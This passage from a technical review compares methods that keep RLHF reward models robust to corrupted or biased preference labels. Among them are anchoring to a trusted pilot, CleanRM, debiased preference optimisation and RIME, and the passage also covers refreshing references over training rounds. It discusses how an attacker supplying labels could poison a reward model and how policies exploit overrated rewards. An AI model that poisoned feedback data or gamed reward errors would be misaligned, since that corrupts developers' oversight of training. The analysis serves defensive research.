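| How training limits change | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Averaging old and new parameters | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Stopping early | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Training fewer parameters | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
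| Penalty on parameter distance | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Penalty on middle-layer activations | 2.14 | 4.42 | 8.22 |
| Penalty on final-layer activations | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every method of limiting change improved accuracy on the two datasets the model had not trained on. The penalty on parameter distance is the simplest anchor described earlier, with the pretrained model in place of a pilot reward. It did best on UltraFeedback, and the penalty on final-layer activations did best on Anthropic Helpful by a large margin. The comparison did not include a penalty on the reward gaps.

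Across all the datasets and both model families, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other weak-to-strong methods. Its one clear failure was with the Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3, which was 2.61 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful than the small model that had labelled its data. Without the anchor, the gap was only 0.04 points. Changing the anchor's strength or layer did not solve the problem.

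To measure how much of ANCHOR's benefit comes from resisting wrong labels, Le and colleagues compared the large models with others of the same size trained on the original labels. On unfamiliar datasets, the average shortfall was 6.37 points without an anchor and 5.45 points with one. They attribute 1.15 points of the shortfall without an anchor, and 0.23 points of the shortfall with one, to the small model's labels. The other 5.22 points in each case reflect differences between datasets. The anchor therefore removed most of the small part that came from imperfect labels, but some of this could be a general improvement in features that would also help a model trained on correct labels.

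Accuracy on familiar data would not have predicted these differences well. One alternative method, in which the large model writes explanations to help the small one choose labels, gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 on HelpSteer3, its own training dataset. A developer testing an anchor should therefore include kinds of prompts that neither the pilot nor the later data cover well.

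Weaker anchors worked better. Of the three strengths Le and colleagues tried (λ = 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001), the smallest gave the best results throughout, and an even smaller one might have done better. These values don't indicate the right strength for an anchor on reward gaps, because the two penalties measure different quantities. In one typical run, ANCHOR increased training time by 14% and left peak memory use unchanged.

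### Correcting noisy ratings with a few clean ones

CleanRM, by Pan and colleagues, uses trusted labels to estimate how unreliable the other labels are. It works with ratings of single responses, reduced to good or bad, instead of comparisons between responses. Products can easily collect such ratings from likes and clicks. Pan and colleagues leave extending the method to comparisons for future work.

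For each response, CleanRM estimates μ, the chance that someone recorded a good response as bad, and ν, the chance that someone recorded a bad one as good. With 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected label is

(recorded label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

If both error rates are 20%, a recorded "good" becomes 1.33 and a recorded "bad" becomes −0.33. On average, this is the same correction that recovered a 70% preference rate in the section on pilot size, except that CleanRM's error rates can vary between responses.

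The training loss uses the same weights. For a recorded "good", it is 1.33 times the loss for a good label minus 0.33 times the loss for a bad one. If the estimated error rates are right, this equals, on average, the loss on the true label. The weighting also increases random error. At error rates of 40%, the weights become 3 and −2, so each label can shift the reward much more in either direction.

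CleanRM estimates the error rates by matching the corrected labels with clean labels on similar responses. A separate network predicts the rates, and training adjusts it until the matched labels agree as closely as possible. The proof that this finds the right rates assumes that every response has both good and bad clean examples close to it. An attack on a topic that the clean set doesn't cover would violate this assumption.

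Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. They kept 5% of the training ratings clean and randomly flipped some of the others. The chance of a flip depended on the score that a reward model trained on clean ratings gave the response. They measured R² on clean test ratings, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the average rating for every response.

| Method | Clean labels used | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
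|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | None | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Gold loss correction | 5% | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| TrainRef | 5% | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 5% | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

SelectiveRM, an earlier method from the same group, was the best of the twelve methods that used no clean labels. TrainRef was the best of the eight existing methods that used them. The two differed by at most 0.012, so having clean labels alone helped surprisingly little.

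Gold loss correction, the best method in the image experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, did worse here than SelectiveRM. Gold loss correction estimates one set of error rates for the whole dataset, which suited the image experiments because the errors there depended only on the class. When Pan and colleagues made CleanRM use a single error rate, its R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. So a developer with a trusted pilot needs to know more than the average error rate in the later data.

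CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error on every dataset, but not the lowest mean absolute error. On HelpSteer, its mean absolute error was 0.163, while another method's was 0.076. Which method is best depends partly on how much a few large errors matter, and they may matter a lot if a policy learns to exploit them.

The researchers also varied the size of the clean set from 1% to 5% of the training data. On UltraFeedback, the benefit levelled off at about 3%. Additional clean labels made almost no difference when 5% of the other labels were wrong, but helped noticeably when 15% were. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² stayed above 0.80 throughout, and a larger clean set changed little when 20% of labels were wrong.

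These small percentages may be hard to reproduce with an ordinary pilot. HelpSteer has about 37,000 rated responses, so 5% is still around 1,850 clean ratings. All the methods in the main comparison also started from an existing reward model, which had already learned useful features from other preference data. One that starts from an ordinary language model might need more clean labels. Starting from an existing reward model could also defeat the purpose of the clean set if that model had learned from contaminated data.

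Better rewards led to better policies. Pan and colleagues used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two policies with 8 billion parameters each, then tested them on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A language model judged whether each response was safe, and higher scores are better.

| Policy and test | No correction | SelectiveRM | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
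| Qwen3, FFT | 0.287 | 0.432 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3, DAN | 0.595 | 0.661 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1, HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.648 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1, FFT | 0.399 | 0.544 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama 3.1, DAN | 0.463 | 0.531 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

The researchers trained policies with six reward models. The policies ranked in the same order in every test, and that order matched the reward models' ranking by R² on PKU-SafeRLHF. This is encouraging because a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. But training lasted only 20 updates, which leaves little time for a policy to find responses that the reward model overrates. The results also don't include a policy trained with a reward model that learned only from clean labels, so we don't know how much of the damage CleanRM repaired.

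### Subtracting the errors of an AI judge

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the suspect labels come from a language model that judges responses in place of people. The developer has many of these labels and a smaller set of comparisons that people have labelled. The AI judge also labels the smaller set, so the developer can see how its labels differ from people's.

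One of their methods modifies direct preference optimisation. Its loss is

(average loss on the AI-labelled data) − (average, over the human-labelled pairs, of the loss with the AI label minus the loss with the human label).

The second term estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. Suppose that, across many pairs, people prefer the longer response 70% of the time and the AI judge prefers it 42% of the time. Comparing the two sets of labels on the human-labelled pairs gives an estimate of this 28-point difference. Correcting for it restores the 70% on average, whereas an anchor would remove only part of the bias.

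However, removing the bias can add a lot of random error. With n human labels alone, the variance of the estimated rate is 0.7 × 0.3 / n = 0.21/n. With the correction and unlimited AI labels, it is

(share of pairs where the two labels disagree − squared difference between their average rates) / n.

If the judge disagrees with people on 37% of pairs, the variance is (0.37 − 0.28²)/n = 0.29/n, which makes the corrected estimate noisier than one that ignores the AI labels. If the judge had no overall bias and disagreed on only 5% of pairs, the variance would be 0.05/n, and each human label would be as informative as about four used without the AI labels. Xia and colleagues' error bounds also shrink as disagreement becomes rarer. A developer should therefore compare the method with training on the trusted labels alone, as well as with training on the mixture.

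Their experiments covered positive film reviews, summaries and dialogue. To create known biases, they adjusted the AI judges to favour the first response listed, the longer response, or the response the judge itself would be more likely to write. The judges agreed with the trusted labels on 63.0%, 63.1% and 67.1% of pairs respectively, so they disagreed about as often as the judge in the example above. By default, 20% of the comparisons had trusted labels.

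Both methods improved on simply mixing trusted and AI labels, and came close to policies trained on all the available clean labels. The AI labels' biases are systematic, so these experiments are more relevant to contamination than ones with randomly flipped labels would be. But the "human" labels also came from models, a sentiment classifier for the film reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks. The results therefore show that the methods can recover one model's preferences from another model's biased labels, but they don't show how the methods would perform with a small set of real human labels, which would have their own inconsistencies and biases.

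The correction works only if the trusted pairs are similar to the pairs that the AI judge labels. If different models wrote the two sets of responses, the method gives more weight to trusted pairs that resemble the new ones. For each response in a pair, it divides the probability that the new source would produce it by the probability that the old source would, then multiplies the two ratios to get the pair's weight. If each response is three times as likely under the new source, the pair counts nine times. When the sources differ a lot, a handful of pairs can dominate the correction and make it very noisy. A developer who used an old pilot this way would face the same problem if the policy had since changed.

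Their other method avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption by directly estimating how often people would prefer a policy's responses to the starting model's. It takes the AI judge's estimate and subtracts the judge's bias, as measured on the human-labelled pairs. For a fixed policy, a version of this estimate makes the best possible use of the data in large samples. This guarantee holds only if the judge's predicted preference rates approach people's actual rates, so it does not apply to a judge with a lasting bias.

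### Filtering labels without a trusted subset

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, had earlier tried to train simulated robots with comparisons that were partly wrong and no trusted labels. Their method checks each label against the reward model's own predictions. It keeps the label if the model gives it a reasonable probability, reverses it if the probability is below one in a thousand, and ignores it if the probability is in between. The threshold for keeping labels is more lenient early in training, when the model's predictions are less reliable.

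Such a filter depends heavily on the initial reward model, because a poor one will reject good labels and then learn from the wrong labels it has kept. RIME therefore gives the reward model a warm start. Before any comparisons arrive, the robot explores by seeking unfamiliar states, and the reward model learns to predict how unfamiliar each state is. This teaches the model something about the task's possible states, but not what people want.

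Cheng and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The next table gives results with 30% of the labels flipped at random. The numbers are total rewards for the walking robot and success rates for the robot pressing a button.

| Parts of RIME in use | Walking | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 22.0% |
| Warm start | 483 | 25.8% |
| Filtering and reversing labels | 457 | 64.7% |
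| All | 741 | 80.0% |

Each number is an average of five runs, and the results varied considerably between runs. In the walking task, the warm start and the filter each did little alone but worked well together. This indirectly supports starting the final reward model from a pilot reward, though nobody has tested doing that with the filter. A pilot reward should contain much more information about people's preferences than a measure of novelty does.

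The experiments also included label smoothing, which amounts to anchoring every pair to equal preference. Cheng and colleagues changed a label of 1 to 0.95, which corresponds to λ = 0.11 with the probability penalty. Smoothing gave almost no benefit. The walking robot scored 425 with smoothing and 431 without, and in a hammering task the success rate was 4.2% with smoothing and 8.6% without. Uncertainty about every pair does not help to identify the right preference, so an anchor needs an informative reference to be useful.

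More labels helped, as expected with random errors. With 30% of labels flipped, increasing the number of comparisons from 500 to 1,000 raised the walking score from 493 to 741. In the button task, increasing comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 raised the success rate from 38.8% to 80.0%.

The simulated labeller also made filtering easier than it would be with language models. Before the flips, it always preferred the run with the higher true reward, so a label that strongly contradicted a good reward model was almost certainly wrong. If people honestly disagreed 30% of the time, many labels that contradicted the reward model would be correct reports of a minority view.

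Two other tests did not rely on randomly flipped labels. In one, the simulated labeller gave more weight to the end of each clip, which is a systematic bias. RIME scored 952 in the walking task, compared with 763 for the method it was built on. In the other, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted an expert's hand-written reward. The robot trained with RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row, and RIME clearly outperformed the earlier method. The result is impressive, but it covers a single task, and a label that contradicts the expert's reward is not always a mistake.

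R3M, the outlier-correcting method of Bukharin and colleagues, also needs no trusted labels. It can make the reward model worse when a shared bias has reversed the majority preference, as the section on anchor strength showed. RIME has the same weakness, because it will treat honest labels as errors if its reward model has learned the bias.

### Which kinds of corruption the experiments covered

No experiment in the table below had an attacker choose which labels to corrupt. The most relevant evidence on systematic errors comes from experiments that used weak or biased models in place of people.

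| Method | What it needs | Corruption in the tests | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBRR (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | An informative hand-written reward | A noisier labeller in one task | Random |
| ANCHOR (Le and colleagues) | A frozen copy of the pretrained model | Labels from a smaller model | Systematic |
| CleanRM (Pan and colleagues) | Clean ratings for 1% to 5% of the data | Flips that were more likely for some responses than others | Random, at rates that vary by response |
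| Debiased preference optimisation (Xia and colleagues) | Trusted comparisons, 20% by default | AI judges that favoured a position, length or style | Systematic |
| RIME (Cheng and colleagues) | No trusted labels | Flips of 10% to 30%, a labeller who overweighted the end of each clip, and inexperienced people | Mostly random |
| Anchoring to a trusted pilot | Trusted comparisons from before the contamination | None | Untested |

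## Renewing the anchor as the model changes

A developer who trains in several rounds has to decide whether to renew the reference. A fixed reference has to extrapolate to responses unlike those in the pilot, and such responses become more common as the policy changes.

### Why a fixed reference ages

Zhao defines the problem as a reward model's generalisation gap, the difference between how well it predicts preferences on the kind of responses it learned from and how well it predicts them on the trained policy's responses. Training the policy tends to widen this gap, because the policy produces lengths and formats, and exploits loopholes, that were rare in the reward model's training comparisons.

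Suppose the pilot's responses ran from 50 to 300 words, and people preferred the longer ones because the short ones left things out. A reference that learned this trend might score a 1,000-word response 2.0 higher than a 500-word one. But careful labellers find the longer response tedious and pick it only 30% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of −0.85. Even if every later label is honest, the gap penalty with λ = 1 produces a final gap of 1.48. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by 4.4 if the drift penalty has strength β = 1, and by more than two million if β = 0.1. Collecting more honest labels doesn't help, because λ weights the penalty against their average loss, not their total loss.

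In practice, reward models become less accurate on newer data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers retrained the reward model as each new batch of comparisons arrived. On batches collected after its training data, a reward model typically matched 55% to 60% of the labels for static chats and 50% to 55% for interactive ones, where guessing would match 50%. Some of the mismatches must come from noisy labels, which limit any model's accuracy. But adding a batch to the training data improved accuracy on that batch with little effect on earlier ones, which suggests that the batches differed.

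*HPSv3++* (2026) found a subtler symptom in a study of image generators. During reinforcement learning, the standard deviation of a fixed reward model's scores for images made from the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82. The images were also becoming more alike, so part of the fall may be correct. With the paper's improved reward model, the spread rose, but its training directly rewarded spread, so this alone doesn't show that it judged the images better. A comparison by 12 annotators is more convincing. They viewed images from generators trained on the two reward models, and 77.5% of the time they preferred those from the generator trained on the improved one.

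### Frozen, rolling and refreshed references

When a developer repeats the RLHF cycle, there are three ways to set the reference before refitting the reward in each round.

- With a frozen reference, the developer uses the original r_ref in every round.
- With a rolling reference, the developer replaces r_ref with the reward from the previous round.
- With a refreshed reference, the developer collects a new batch of trusted comparisons on current responses and fits r_ref to the trusted data again.

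For a linear reward, a frozen reference keeps the parameters within B/λ of the pilot's, the limit derived for the anchored loss, however many rounds there are. A rolling reference limits only the distance covered in one round. If θ_0 contains the pilot's parameters and θ_t those of the reward after round t, then

‖θ_T − θ_0‖ ≤ ‖θ_1 − θ_0‖ + ‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ T · B/λ.

Ten rounds can therefore move the reward up to ten times as far. Drift on a single pair is slower than this worst case because labels that the reward already predicts have little effect on it. With B = 1, λ = 1 and every later label favouring the worse response, the gap falls by 2.8 in ten rounds, compared with a limit of 10. With a frozen reference, the gap falls by 0.57 in the first round and then stops changing.

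The next table tracks two pairs, again with λ = 1 and a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately. On the familiar pair, the pilot's gap of 0.85 is correct, but only 42% of later labels favour the first response because of contamination. On the unfamiliar pair, which has the long responses, the pilot's gap of 2.0 is wrong and the later labels are uncontaminated.

| Reference | Familiar pair, round 1 | Familiar pair, round 5 | Familiar pair, round 10 | Unfamiliar pair, round 1 | Unfamiliar pair, round 5 | Unfamiliar pair, round 10 |
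|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Rolling | 0.62 | 0.07 | −0.19 | 1.48 | 0.15 | −0.49 |
| Refreshed | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Correct gap | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.85 |

(The refreshed row ignores random error and assumes that the trusted batches cover both pairs.)

With the rolling reference, contaminated labels reverse the correct ranking in the sixth round, the same round in which honest labels correct the wrong one. Both gaps eventually settle where the later labels alone would put them. A rolling reference delays the effect of contamination but doesn't prevent it. The delay also makes contamination harder to spot, because a developer who compares each reward model only with the previous one sees a series of small changes. Keeping the original r_ref and measuring the total distance from it is safer.

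*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) offers a compromise for image generators, in which the reference moves with the model until its divergence from the initial model exceeds a threshold, and then freezes. If a developer did the same with a linear reward and never accepted a reference more than δ from the pilot's parameters, the final reward's parameters would stay within δ + B/λ of the pilot's in every round. This bound would also limit honest corrections.

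### What policy training shows about moving references

In policy training, the reference is an earlier version of the policy, and it can also be either fixed or moving. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists current methods of both kinds. For example, Kimi K1.5 and K2 measure each update from the current policy, while direct preference optimisation keeps its starting model as the reference.

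Under the formula for the best policy, each round of training multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(reward gap / β). If the new policy then becomes the reference, the next round multiplies those odds again. With an unchanged reward, ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1, so a penalty that looks strict in each round is loose overall. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that refreshing a reference weakens it as an anchor to the original model's abilities. It recommends keeping the reference fixed and raising β or stopping earlier, unless the algorithm was designed for a moving reference.

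Errors can also pass from one round to the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preferences have distorted a policy, using it as the next reference builds the distortion into the next objective. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse the long-run behaviour of loops in which the current policy influences both the next reference and the responses people compare. They prove that large updates on mostly self-generated responses can make the policy oscillate if preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). If preferences follow a consistent order, the policy can collapse onto a few responses. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence. These results concern anchors on the policy, and no equivalent analysis seems to exist for a rolling anchor on the reward.

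### The cost of fresh trusted labels

A refreshed reference avoids both ageing and cumulative drift, but the developer has to keep collecting trusted labels. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 on a pair takes about 120 of them, so starting again in each of ten rounds would take 1,200. Pooling trusted batches works better. As long as preferences haven't changed, ten batches of 100 labels reduce the standard error from 0.22 to 0.07, and the developer can use later batches to cover kinds of response that earlier ones missed.

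Some projects already do this kind of recurring work. In *PrefPI* (2026), which uses preferences to steer policies towards behaviour they rarely show, two of the comparison methods refit their reward model in every round, using 50 newly labelled sequences of actions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a method that takes less work: in each iteration, a model that scores written critiques is recalibrated on the data that has human feedback, and then scores the rest.

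New batches are collected after any breach or strain has had time to build up, so the developer can't trust them for being early and has to screen the labellers and protect the data every time. The current policy also writes the responses being labelled, so even honest labels may reward an unwanted trait that accompanies quality, as in the alignment-tampering experiments.

Pooling is a mistake if genuine preferences change. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes earlier work that gives older comparisons exponentially less weight, which kept losses bounded where standard direct preference optimisation got worse. If later data is contaminated, though, the same rule would discount the trusted pilot labels most. A developer could instead apply the rule only to the trusted batches.

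### Relaxing the anchor on unfamiliar responses

The developer could instead weaken the anchor wherever the pilot has no similar comparisons, which takes less work. The Fisher-weighted penalty does this automatically for a linear reward. With the gap penalty, the developer could give each anchor pair a weight that decreases with its distance from the nearest pilot pair, measured in the model's internal features.

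In the example with long responses, lowering λ from 1 to 0.05 changes the final gap from 1.48 to −0.34, so honest labels correct the ranking in the first round. But lowering λ helps an attacker just as much. If the reference's gap of 2.0 was right and the attacker supplies every later label on this kind of pair, the gap falls only to 1.23 with λ = 1, but to −1.54 with λ = 0.05.

An attacker may easily supply every label for unfamiliar responses, because these responses are rare at first. If only 20 later comparisons involve some odd format, the attacker needs 20 labels. An attacker who can also write responses could add a strange phrase to an ordinary answer so that it counts as unfamiliar, which would remove the protection from topics that the pilot covers well. Requiring a minimum anchor strength everywhere limits the damage, but a minimum of 0.05 still lets the parameters of a linear reward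 move 20 times as far as λ = 1 does. New trusted labels are therefore most useful on unfamiliar responses. Until those labels arrive, the developer can use the drift penalty to keep the policy from producing many such responses.

### Four rounds of simulated feedback

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the most systematic experiment on repeated rounds. Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score on the learned reward keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. The experiment ran four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for simulating human feedback, with a policy of 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers and also scored the results. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, and most configurations had eight repetitions.

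After one round, policies that had moved far from the starting model had true scores below zero. When the researchers restarted the policy from the original model each round, this collapse had disappeared by the fourth round, and the learned reward agreed more closely with the true one. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

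The researchers found that training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest batch or a fixed-size sample from every batch. By the fourth round, the full set had four times as much data as the alternatives, which probably explains much of its advantage.

They also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds, by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their parameters. With reward models of 70 million parameters, none of these did much better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did almost as well as training on all the data.

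Policies that continued from the previous round did worse than those that restarted. Once such a policy had overoptimised, it didn't recover, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that started each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies improved steadily but never matched those that fully restarted.

All the labels came from the same reliable source, so the experiment shows the value of fresh trusted labels but does not test the effect of contamination. Keeping all the data also protects a pilot less as new batches accumulate. With equal batches, the pilot makes up a quarter of the comparisons after four rounds and a tenth after ten. A developer who wants constant protection would have to give the pilot a fixed share of the training loss.

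### When the policy shapes its own reward model

Retraining on the policy's responses can also create a loop, even when every label is correct. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe this loop by writing the learned reward as the true value of a response plus an error. A policy that maximises the sum moves partly towards better responses and partly towards ones with large positive errors. People then label the overrated responses and retraining lowers their rewards, but by then the policy has moved on to others that the reward model overrates.

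They treat the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. A far-sighted policy would take into account how its responses will change the next reward model. Ordinary training ignores this effect, and their method, foresighted policy optimisation, puts it back as a correction to the reward. In its simplest form the correction is

−γ · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where U is the true value, ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the strength. It penalises overrated responses, especially those whose rewards retraining would change most. Since nobody knows U, a second version looks at how the reward changed in the last update. If retraining has just lowered a response's reward, the response was probably overrated.

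In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, ordinary training approached the best behaviour and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. A larger network mostly prevented this drift without any correction, as did training on the full history of labels. The result for the full history fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping all the data works best. However, increasing the memory from the last 50 examples to the last 500 did not reliably help.

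The test on language models was small. The policy had one billion parameters and trained for 500 steps. Another copy of the same model labelled the data in place of humans. A separate language model then compared answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
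| Correction using past reward changes, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result overstates the benefit because that version queried the simulated labeller about all eight candidate responses at each step, while standard training received a label only for the response it chose. The second comparison is fairer, but its result would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance level in a two-sided test, and each method had only one training run. The simulated labeller also favoured text to which the original model assigned high probability, so training did not directly target the truthfulness measured in the final test.

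Gauthier and colleagues did not anchor the reward. A strong frozen anchor would probably make the loop worse where the reference is wrong, because retraining could no longer fully correct the score of an overrated response, and the policy would keep producing it.

### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Another approach comes from continual learning, which studies how to train a model on new tasks without losing old ones. Instead of adding a penalty, it changes the direction of each training step. The image reward model *HPSv3++* uses a version called orthogonal gradient descent. At each step, it computes the gradient g_new on a batch of new comparisons and g_ref on a batch of old ones. If their inner product is positive, the new update should also help with the old comparisons, so training applies it unchanged. Otherwise, training uses

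g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref.

The projection removes the part of the update that would raise the loss on the old batch. For example, if g_new is (1, −1) and g_ref is (0, 1), the projected gradient is (1, 0).

Training this way on about 191,000 new comparisons, with 285,000 old ones as the reference, lowered accuracy on the old test from 77.6% to 76.5%. Accuracy on new tests rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for judging how an image looks and from 67.4% to 79.8% for judging how well it follows the prompt. But the paper includes no model trained on the same new data without projection, so it is unclear how much forgetting the projection prevented.

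*COPR* (2024) includes such a control, but for policies rather than reward models. A language model learned to imitate preferred responses in dialogue, then summaries, then film reviews. With ordinary training, its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fall was 0.013 with both a similar projection method and elastic weight consolidation, the parameter penalty described earlier, so projection had no clear advantage over a penalty. The paper's own method penalises departures from earlier policies. Removing that penalty lowered the average score from 0.774 to 0.700, a larger drop than from removing any other part.

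With a trusted pilot as the old data, projection would block contaminated updates that conflict with the pilot, but also honest corrections that do, and it has no λ to trade one off against the other. Like the gap penalty, it relies on an average, so it can miss reversals on a few pilot pairs. Because r_ref already minimises the pilot loss, the pilot's gradient is close to zero when training starts. The gradient from a small batch of pilot pairs is then mostly noise, so projection gives little reliable protection until the reward has begun to move away from r_ref.
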